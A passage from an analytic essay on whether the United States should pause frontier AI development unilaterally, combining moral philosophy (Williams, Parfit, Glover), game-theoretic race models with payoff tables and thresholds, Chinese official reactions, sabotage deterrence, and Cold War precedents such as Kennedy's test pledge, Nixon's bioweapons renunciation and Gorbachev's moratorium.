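Alexander's exception also gives a country little excuse for refusing a short pause. It applies when keeping the norm means losing, so he does not think a blogger may start spreading misinformation just because less honest rivals take 10 percent of possible subscribers. A country with a seven-month lead would still be about a month ahead after a six-month pause.

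### When somebody else would do it

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing weapons because another scientist would take it otherwise. Glover writes that most of us are not inclined to take this argument very seriously, but that it is hard to refute if you judge decisions mainly by the difference they make.

One reply is that people can do wrong together even if none of them makes a noticeable difference alone. In Derek Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, described in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, they leave the victims in agony. This reply is useful against a customer or junior employee who claims that their own part makes no difference. The US government cannot make that claim, since it could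 stop all the leading American developers by law.

The reply also fails to cover the hardest case, in which racing would lower the total risk. Kagan (2011) distinguishes harms that many people cause together from acts that seem wrong but have the best result. In this case racing would be an act of the second kind, and anyone who still opposed it would need a reason other than its consequences.

Bernard Williams offers such a reason in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973): people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. In his example, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and will kill all twenty if he refuses. The villagers beg him to accept. Williams thinks Jim probably should shoot, but objects to any theory that makes this obvious, because it ignores the fact that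 Jim would be the killer.

In Williams's other example, George, a chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he declines, it will hire someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Williams thinks George would not be wrong to refuse. A cautious country in an AI race resembles George more than Jim, because it would be doing the dangerous work itself, hoping to do it better than someone else would, with no guarantee that this would save anyone.

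George has one advantage over a country in an AI race, because taking the job keeps the eager chemist out of it. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, shows why this can be a smaller gain than it seems. The person you displace takes another job and displaces someone else, so the real effect depends on the whole chain. The eager chemist might join another weapons laboratory. In an AI race, the American programme does not take a place that China's would have filled, so both continue, and either could cause a catastrophe. The American programme replaces the Chinese one only if it finishes first and its result then prevents the Chinese system from doing harm.

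Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) covers Glover's reply to Williams, which Glover called "The Solzhenitsyn principle" after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover points out that refusing can have good side effects, because acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A country that refused to build superintelligence might make it easier for officials and scientists elsewhere to object. An expected-value calculation should include this benefit, though it is hard to estimate.

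### What the argument asks of a state

The statement that a country must not build something that may kill everyone combines claims about inevitability, doing harm, and consent. These claims have different consequences for a government that thinks its own programme might prevent a worse one.

A wrong act is still wrong if someone else would have done it anyway. If I shoot a man whom somebody else would have shot a minute later, I have still killed him. So "China will build it anyway" is not a defence of building it. But a government that says this may mean that its own system would be safer and would stop the Chinese one from doing harm. It is then claiming to prevent something worse, and it has to support both parts of that claim with evidence.

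Officials should also ask how much they themselves are making the outcome inevitable. Defector's opinion piece *What If We Could Have A Future?* accuses worried people in the AI industry of wanting everyone to accept AI development as inevitable, so that the public discusses how to build it and never whether to. The piece also ridicules the idea that current AI could be dangerous, a position that is hard to maintain after the breach at Hugging Face. The accusation about inevitability doesn't depend on that position, but it is unfair to those in the industry who have asked governments for the means to slow down.

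If doing harm is worse than allowing it, a country has more reason to avoid causing a catastrophe than to prevent China from causing one. It might then be right to pause even if the total risk rose somewhat. But this distinction is harder to apply to a government. Private companies do most of the building in the United States, so a government that leaves them alone might say that it, too, is only allowing harm. This defence is weak because the government has legal authority over those companies and none over Chinese ones, and it is weaker still if the government buys their models or urges them to go faster. Protecting citizens is also one of a government's main duties, so allowing harm is a more serious failure for a government than for a bystander, just as it is for a police officer who could have stopped a killer.

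The principle that it is wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent needs exceptions, since every driver and airline puts strangers at some risk. A more plausible version requires a justification that the people at risk could accept. The justification might be that the risk is tiny and they benefit from the same practice, or that the action reduces a danger they already face, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient.

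If racing lowered everyone's chance of being killed, an American government could justify it to people in Kenya or Brazil the way a surgeon justifies operating without consent. It could not do so if racing raised their risk and the purpose was to keep America ahead. The demand for consent is therefore a strong objection to racing for national advantage and a weaker one to racing for safety. The comparison with surgery is also generous to the government, which has a great deal to gain from superintelligence, while a surgeon usually gains nothing from choosing one treatment over another. The government could also ask other countries what they want, just as a surgeon should ask the patient if there is time.

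Consent also matters when humans are put at risk for the benefit of AIs. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. An expected-value calculation can favor this gamble if the imagined future is valuable enough, but the people who would die if it failed could reasonably refuse, because the gains would go to others.

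### Whom a government answers to

A government has good reason to put its own citizens' security first. They elect it, pay for it and obey its laws, and rely on it for protection no other government will provide. If every state looks after its own people, most people will have a state looking after them. An American president may therefore choose a higher L than a neutral observer would.

But extinction would kill every American too. A president who cared only about Americans would still have to weigh that risk against the value of leading, using the higher L.

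There are also limits to how far a government may put its own people first. A father may pay for his own daughter's education and not for a stranger's, but he may not drive through the stranger's village at a deadly speed to get his daughter to a better school, even if another father is about to do the same. Similarly, a government may spend its money on its own citizens, but it needs a stronger justification for exposing foreigners to a risk of death. Self-defence can justify harming an attacker, but it much less easily justifies endangering people in countries that threaten nobody.

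More than three-quarters of humanity lives in neither the United States nor China. These people would die in a catastrophe caused by either country, but they have no say in what either government does and less to gain from the race. According to Buterin, it is natural to think that all humanity should share technology this important, and that a few people in one country should not decide who becomes a second-class citizen. Someone in Nigeria may care a little whether America or China leads, but has far more reason to care about the total risk of catastrophe.

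Under international law, a state can owe something to foreigners for what private companies do on its soil. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in the United States. It reasoned that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury in another state. This principle is harder to apply to a disputed chance of extinction than to fumes that have already killed crops, and no court could award damages after extinction.

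People in third countries might prefer the United States to keep developing frontier AI if an American pause would leave a more reckless developer in the lead. A government that claims to be racing for everyone's safety could publish its risk estimates, let foreign experts examine them, and ask other governments whether they agree. If it refused to do any of this, people in those countries would have reason to doubt that their safety was its motive.

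### A race that slightly lowers the risk

Suppose again that only the first superintelligence matters. An American system would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and a Chinese one 24 percent. The American risk might be lower for the reason Decker gives, that a leader has more time for monitoring and delay. If the United States races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. If it stops for good, the extra time lowers the risk from the Chinese system to 22 percent. To set aside the strategic question, suppose also that the value of the future doesn't depend on which country leads.

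| What happens | If the United States races | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| An American system kills everyone | 16% | 0% |
| A Chinese system kills everyone | 4.8% | 22% |
| Total risk | 20.8% | 22% |

Racing has the higher expected value because it lowers the total risk by 1.2 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is about 96 million lives saved in expectation.

An absolute duty not to build such a system requires the United States to stop. A more moderate view holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but that enough benefit can outweigh the difference. This view usually also requires the United States to stop. By racing, the United States creates 16 points of risk to prevent 17.2 points of risk from China. If it counts harm it causes as even 10 percent worse than harm it fails to prevent, it should stop. Jim would prevent twenty killings by committing one, so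 he should refuse only if he counts a killing he commits as more than twenty times as bad as one he fails to prevent. It is therefore consistent to tell Jim to shoot and the United States to stop.

Under the moderate view, the answer changes if the rival is much more dangerous. Suppose the American system carried a 10 percent risk and the Chinese one 60 percent, with or without extra time. Racing would then create 8 points of risk and prevent 48. Even a government that counted harm it caused as three times as bad as harm it failed to prevent would race, though the absolute duty would still forbid it.

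People in third countries might also prefer racing in the original case, if they believed the numbers. But those numbers depend on American officials' judgment that American developers are slightly safer than Chinese ones. If the risk from the American system were 22 percent instead of 20, racing would raise the total to 22.4 percent, and expected value would favour stopping too. Pace imagines a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety".

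Alexander's explanation of the rule against assassination applies here. Many more governments will believe they are the careful ones than actually are, so a rule that lets a country race on a small estimated advantage would let its rival race too. Even someone who cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to require a large margin of safety before racing.

The two approaches differ less on a short pause. Suppose the United States uses part of its lead for safety research, which cuts the risk from its own system from 20 to 18 percent, and remains just as likely to finish first. The total risk falls from 20.8 to 19.2 percent, and the part the United States causes falls from 16 to 14.4. The pause is then better than racing without one under both expected value and the moderate view. Someone who accepts the absolute duty would still object to what the country does when the pause ends.

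## Predicting whether the rival will pause too

When one country pauses, its rival can stop without being overtaken, but it can also win more easily by carrying on. Which it prefers depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and how much it wants to come first. A government considering a pause therefore needs to know what its rival believes as well as what its rival is building.

### Three games

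Suppose that building superintelligence first is worth 10 points to a country and coming second is worth 2. If the United States and China both race or both pause, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 6 points. If only one races, it has a 75% chance of coming first, so it can expect 8 points and the pausing country 4. Racing also endangers both countries, and the expected harm must be subtracted from these figures. The numbers are illustrative, and the American result comes first in each cell.

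If racing by either country costs both of them 1 point, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States and China each do better by racing, whether the other races or pauses. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 5, although each would get 6 if both paused. An American pause would not persuade China to stop, because China gets 7 by racing while the United States pauses.

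If the danger costs both countries 4 points, they are in a trust game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt.

| Trust game | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does best by matching the other, so neither gains by abandoning a joint pause or by stopping alone while both are racing. With these numbers, the United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 50 percent likely to pause. Pausing first can work in this game, because once China sees that the United States has stopped and will stay stopped, China does better by pausing too.

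So far, we have assumed that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that the danger from each racing country takes 4 points from both countries, for a loss of 8 points each if both race.

| Pausing is always best | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | −2, −2 |

Only the payoff from a mutual race has changed, but each country now does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If China races, the United States gets 0 points by pausing and loses 2 by racing too.

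A government that thinks the danger is small compared with the prize is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks the danger is large is in a trust game if it believes one country racing is about as dangerous as two. If it instead believes its own programme adds a lot of danger even when the rival is racing, it should pause whatever the rival does. Two governments with different beliefs can be in different games with each other.

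Fear of losing matters less than people often assume to which game best describes the AI race. In the model in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual pause. Because its rival has stopped, a country tempted to break the pause only has to weigh winning against the risk of doom, however bad losing would be. Fear of losing matters when the country doubts that its rival has stopped. The essay compares this to nuclear weapons. Each side gained by building them whatever the other did, but neither wanted to fire first if the other would hold back and could retaliate.

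### Earlier models of the race

Formal work on such races goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

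In this model, the level of safety a leader can choose and still win is proportional to its lead. Suppose the leader has 0.2 more capability than a rival that takes no precautions. The leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win, but its AI will then cause a disaster about four times in five.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. This supports Shulman's worry that a pause would make the race more dangerous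 if it let China catch up.

The teams in that model choose how carefully to race, and none of them can stop. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study whether countries would hold back at all. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first gets A and the other gets B. Both lose c if either one accelerates, and x is the chance that a country holding back still comes first against one that accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

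(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust game if c is the larger figure. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. The first two tables above follow this model, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter. The gain from accelerating is then 2 points, so the game changes when the danger costs more than that.

In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because they assume that one accelerating country creates the whole cost c. Holding back alone therefore removes no danger. They note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, which is how the third table differs from the second. Their cautious option is also milder than a pause, since the country keeps developing AGI at a normal pace. The model is therefore good evidence that restraint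 can depend on trust, but not evidence about whether a country should stop when its rival won't.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a problem of trust, so rational states should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

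### When a leader should pause while its rival races

Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. The results depend partly on W, the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), and C, the cost of losing control relative to the value of a safe win. Three other quantities matter too:

- **The capability gap, Δ,** is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic strength. It is 0 when the countries are level.
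- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** describes how unsure everyone is about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
- **The safety level, s,** is the chance that the winner's system does not cause a catastrophe. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both countries behave alike, the leader loses with probability P_lose = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Δ/σ)). A country that races against a paused rival gets a boost of B = (1 − s) ÷ σ, which improves its odds of winning by a factor of e^B. The leader should pause while its rival races if

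C ≥ (sW ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1

Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning, but makes the result safe if it does win. The condition compares those two effects.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and e^B − 1 is about 3.48. Multiplying 3.48 by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 gives about 19.7. If the countries are level, P_lose is 0.5 and the threshold is about 8.9. If Δ is 0.2, P_lose falls to about 0.12 and the threshold falls to 1.35.

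The laggard's decision follows a different formula. It answers a pause with a pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_win − 1

where P_win is the leader's chance of winning when both behave alike. At a gap of 0.2, P_win is about 0.88 and the laggard's threshold is about 3.6.

| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Gap (Δ) | C above which the leader pauses even if the rival races | C above which the laggard answers a pause with a pause |
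|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 88% | 0.2 | 1.35 | 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause alone and the rival less willing to follow. At a gap of 0.2, both countries race if C is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader's chance of winning then falls from 88 to 62 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent.

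Evenly matched countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1.6 and in a trust game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Under the same formulas, if C is 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to do the same. If C is 5, a 20 percent chance is enough.

### Testing the thresholds

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a paused country can still win. In the model, pausing means proceeding with maximum safety, and a country that pauses while its rival races wins 18 percent of the time from a level start and 62 percent from a gap of 0.2. That might describe a short pause by a country with a good lead, but a country that stays halted cannot build superintelligence first. If its chance of winning were zero, the rival would always win and the risk would be 15 percent, the same as if both raced. The leader should then race however large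 C is, since it would gain a chance of winning without adding risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that when coming first brings a large advantage, players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their model leaves out the danger that the loser of the race goes on to build its own superintelligence. Including that danger would make stopping one programme more useful.

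The 15 percent risk is also an assumption, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the model, a higher risk makes pausing alone less attractive. For level countries, the threshold for doing so rises from about 5.2 if racing carries a 5 percent risk to about 73 if it carries a 50 percent risk.

This happens because 1 − s determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. A very dangerous race is therefore also a very fast one, and a country that pauses has almost no chance of winning it. If the speed gain is held at its original level, the threshold is about 32 at a 5 percent risk and 0.7 at 50 percent. Because the figure of 8.9 can rise or fall this much, a government should estimate separately how much danger its rival accepts by racing and how much time racing saves the rival.

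In the model, both countries also use the same estimate of C. In practice, the American government might put C at 10 and the Chinese government might put it at 1, in which case, at a gap of 0.2, the United States would pause and China would race. If the American estimate were 1 and the Chinese estimate 5, the countries would be in a trust game, where both might pause or both might race. The United States could then miss a chance to pause because it assumed that China was no more worried than itself.

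### When each side can watch the other

The countries in that model choose once, at the same moment, but real governments can respond to what they see. RAND's model includes a version with many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Until it does, both countries gain something from ordinary progress. With the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, two countries with fixed strategies will both hold back if doing so gives each of them about 0.11 points a round more than cheating. If the chance of AGI is 50 percent, holding back has to give them 1 point more. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but that threat is weak when the game is about to end. Cooperation is therefore easier to establish while AGI still seems some way off, which is a reason to seek it early.

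Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can stop for good at any time, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will then prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster can become stable.

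Each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both race to disaster. If it is moderate, they might both stop immediately or both race to the end. Detecting a stop sooner does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first.

A stop in that model is also irreversible, which reassures the other side. Under Irving's conditional pause, the United States would give up less because it could resume, but China would have to worry that the United States might restart just after China stopped.

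In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume. The danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader pauses once it is far enough beyond what safety research can handle, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Both then pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research.

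This pattern could make a short trial misleading. If the United States were seven months ahead and paused for six months, the trial would end a month before China had reason to stop. Washington might conclude that China would never pause, even though China was only waiting until it had caught up. A longer trial would be a better test, but would give up the whole lead. Washington could instead ask China beforehand to agree to stop when it catches up, but would then have to judge whether to believe the answer.

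Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model as well. If firms can hide new AI systems for some time, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Beijing might therefore reasonably doubt an American pause if it could see only public releases.

### How China might respond

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing rests partly on the assumption that some other actor is already racing or is likely to. For China, the evidence is mainly official speeches, experts' remarks and the incentives of a country that is behind.

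Chinese leaders express fear of losing control of AI. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told an international business audience that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Around the September summit, Xi said the US and China had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, as Mint reported in *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China's cyberspace regulator has also updated its safety framework, which stresses the need to watch whether progress might exceed human expectations and control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The government would have little reason to include this in the framework if it thought the danger was imaginary. But these statements don't show that it considers a catastrophe bad enough,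 or likely enough, to justify a pause.

Chinese officials have answered American proposals to slow down by calling for more development. At the briefing on September 14, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson asked all parties to "jointly promote the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But he was replying to Amodei's essay, which also called for keeping China behind.

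Later remarks by Chinese experts are more informative, because Amodei and Altman had by then said that their companies had slowed down. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Neither man makes national policy, and a partial slowdown by private companies is much weaker evidence of American intentions than a halt ordered by law. Still, these experts saw American companies make some sacrifice to slow down and did not recommend that China do the same.

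Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. China might therefore agree to stop at a specified danger even if it rejects a general halt. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, pointed out that developers may not know beforehand which model will cross its limits. An agreement to stop at that point could therefore come into force too late.

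China's position as the follower gives it another reason to continue. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause at a gap of 0.2 leaves the leader with an 88 percent chance of winning. A Chinese official who fully trusted an American offer could still object that pausing now would keep China in second place.

Many in Beijing do not believe the offer is sincere. A Global Times editorial that Mint quotes accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei supports export controls and a lasting American lead. An American government that halted its own companies by law would be harder to accuse of seeking an advantage.

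Export controls would complicate that message, because they would have to stay in place during a pause and Beijing would see them as proof that Washington still meant to hold China back. A credible promise to share the benefits of safe AI could help by making it less bad to finish second. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold for pausing in response would fall from about 3.6 to 2.2.

Even forms of cooperation that demand less than a pause have made little visible progress. The White House expected the next exchange in the new US–China dialogue on AI in November, but The Free Press Journal reports that the officials concerned did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at that month's APEC summit in Shenzhen. China would therefore most likely respond to an American pause at first by carrying on and trying to catch up. It might become more willing to stop as it caught up, or after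 a serious accident with one of its own models.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country might also pause and threaten to sabotage its rival's most dangerous projects if the rival does not stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

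The threat of sabotage works by reducing the expected gain from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma table, China gains 1 point by racing while the United States pauses, so an expected loss of more than 1 point from sabotage would remove that incentive. A country that had already stopped its own companies would also be demanding from its rival only the restraint it had accepted itself.

For the threat to work, the rival has to believe that the pausing country can find the dangerous project, is willing to damage it, and will leave the rival alone if the project stops. Both sides also need to roughly agree on what counts as too dangerous, which is difficult when developers themselves disagree. If they misjudge each other, the threat could start a war between nuclear powers. The rival might also hide or protect its projects, and a long pause could leave the pausing country with weaker AI for finding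 and disrupting them.

Deterrence can work against the leader too. If China threatened to sabotage an American programme close to superintelligence, the United States would gain less by racing and lose less by pausing. But if it paused, it would be doing so partly because of the threat, and it would still need some assurance that China was not continuing in secret.

### How likely the rival's pause has to be

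A government can calculate how confident it must be that its rival will follow. In the earlier example with L at 0.3, racing was worth 0.705, and an open-ended pause that left a residual risk of 20 percent was worth about 0.63 if the rival carried on. If the rival also stopped, and this cut the risk to 5 percent and let the country keep its 80 percent chance of leading, the outcome would be worth about 0.89. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the rival is at least 28 percent likely to follow.

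A conditional pause requires less confidence that the rival will follow. Suppose that if the rival carries on, the country resumes with the original 25 percent risk and a 70 percent chance of leading. That outcome is worth about 0.68, so an 11 percent chance that the rival will follow is enough to justify the pause. On these numbers, an adviser who puts the chance at 20 percent should support a conditional pause and oppose an open-ended one.

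The chance of success also depends on how long the trial lasts. If the United States were seven months ahead and China would stop only after drawing level, a six-month trial would probably fail, and an eight-month trial might succeed. But if China carried on, the longer trial would be worse for the United States, which would resume slightly behind.

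## What happened when states gave up weapons or tests first

No country has tried a unilateral pause on frontier AI, but nuclear powers have several times given up a weapon or stopped testing before a rival agreed to do the same. Four of these attempts had very different outcomes.

| Who went first | What the country gave up | What the rival did | When the response became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
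| Kennedy, June 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Signed a ban on them | Within eight weeks |
| Nixon, November 1969 | Biological weapons | Signed a ban and secretly broke it | After about 20 years |
| Gorbachev, August 1985 | All nuclear tests | Kept testing | Almost immediately |
| Bush, September 1991 | Most tactical nuclear weapons | Announced similar cuts | Within eight days |

### Osgood's theory of small steps

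In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood argued that mistrust kept the arms race going, because each side's preparations frightened the other into making more. Negotiations could not easily end it, since neither side believed the other's promises. He proposed that one side take a series of conciliatory steps on its own, a strategy he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

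Under GRIT, a country announces each step beforehand, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the country can try other small steps but should not take bigger risks. The country keeps its nuclear weapons throughout, so GRIT requires much less than the unilateral disarmament that philosophers debated in the 1980s.

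A rival can learn more from an action than from a promise, but only if the action involves some sacrifice or risk. This is a problem for Osgood, because the safer a step is for the country that takes it, the less a rival can learn from it about that country's intentions.

### Kennedy and atmospheric tests

Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him as saying, "We will not be the first to resume." The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* records that he called the pledge no substitute for a binding treaty but hoped it would help achieve one.

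The pledge required little sacrifice at first. The two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and neither had exploded one in the atmosphere since. The United States also kept testing underground. Eight days after the speech, officials agreed to avoid underground explosions of 50 kilotons or more until September, so as not to upset the coming talks in Moscow. But at the same meeting they let quiet preparations for atmospheric tests continue, using an airport improvement programme as the cover story for work on Johnston Island in the Pacific, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) shows. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, spent part of the morning of June 21 discussing explosions proposed for 1964, according to his *Office Diary* (1963).

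American officials disagreed about the value of the tests Kennedy had offered to give up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing "in all environments". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the country would be in more danger if every nation remained free to test.

The Soviet Union responded quickly. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt. On July 25, negotiators initialed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on August 5.

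The pledge's contribution is harder to judge. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in the same speech, so the two governments had already agreed to meet. The National Security Archive's history of the negotiations (2003) also describes secret messages between the leaders, the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's wish to isolate China. The United States had proposed such a ban three times since 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected the idea until late spring 1963. The speech probably made it easier for him to accept an agreement he had other reasons to want.

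The agreement also left the arms race largely intact. Both superpowers moved their tests underground, which cost more but let them keep developing weapons. France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere. Kennedy had wanted a test ban partly to keep China from getting the bomb, but China exploded its first one in 1964.

### Nixon and biological weapons

Unlike Kennedy, Nixon gave up an entire class of weapon at once. On November 25, 1969, he announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins.

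American trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs could kill people over very large areas, so the government did not think the weapons were useless. But it considered its nuclear weapons a better deterrent, and it had reason to fear that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap alternative. The speechwriter William Safire recalled asking Nixon why the United States shouldn't keep a few biological weapons to deter an attack. Nixon replied that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

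For some time, the decision looked like a clear success. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that demand in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty included no inspections, and Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their own programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the end of the Soviet Union.

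The West had some warning. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists disagreed about the cause for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the size of the programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

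For about two decades, the Soviet Union built weapons that the United States had given up, and for most of that time American leaders did not know how many. The Soviet Union never used them against the United States, which could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme began before Nixon's decision and might have grown just as large without it.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. The United States had really stopped, but Soviet scientists had no good way to check.

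Osgood's theory fits this case badly. Nixon gave up all the weapons without first taking a small step and waiting for a Soviet response. He could do so because they mattered so little to American strategy, and for the same reason, his decision gave Moscow little evidence of goodwill.

### Gorbachev's moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The halt was to last until the end of the year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, he extended it in January 1986 and again in March, this time until the next American test. The United States tested in April, but Gorbachev renewed the halt after the Chernobyl accident. In August he extended it to January 1, 1987.

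The first months of the Soviet halt, like the start of Kennedy's pledge, required little sacrifice. The Soviet Union had tested a weapon only days before announcing the halt, and it stayed ready to resume. In March 1986, American satellite photographs showed workers digging holes and tunnels at a test site, as Michael Gordon reported in *Soviet Reported Acting to Begin New Atom Tests* (1986).

The Reagan administration refused to join the halt, which it initially dismissed as propaganda. Time reports that it became more interested in December 1985, when Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if both countries stopped testing. The White House explained its refusal that month in a statement held by the Reagan Library. It said that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe, reliable and effective, and that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium in 1961 with about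 40 explosions in several weeks.

Soviet officials were unusually open about the military risk of halting tests. American analysts collected their remarks in August 1986, in a paper now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder on Gorbachev's speeches. General Nikolay Chervov, an arms control spokesman for the General Staff, thought the political benefits outweighed the damage, but warned that the side that keeps testing gains new information while the other "falls significantly behind". The commentator Aleksandr Bovin was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". Gorbachev twice went on television to reassure the public that he would not endanger the country. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders thought the political gains were worth the risk.

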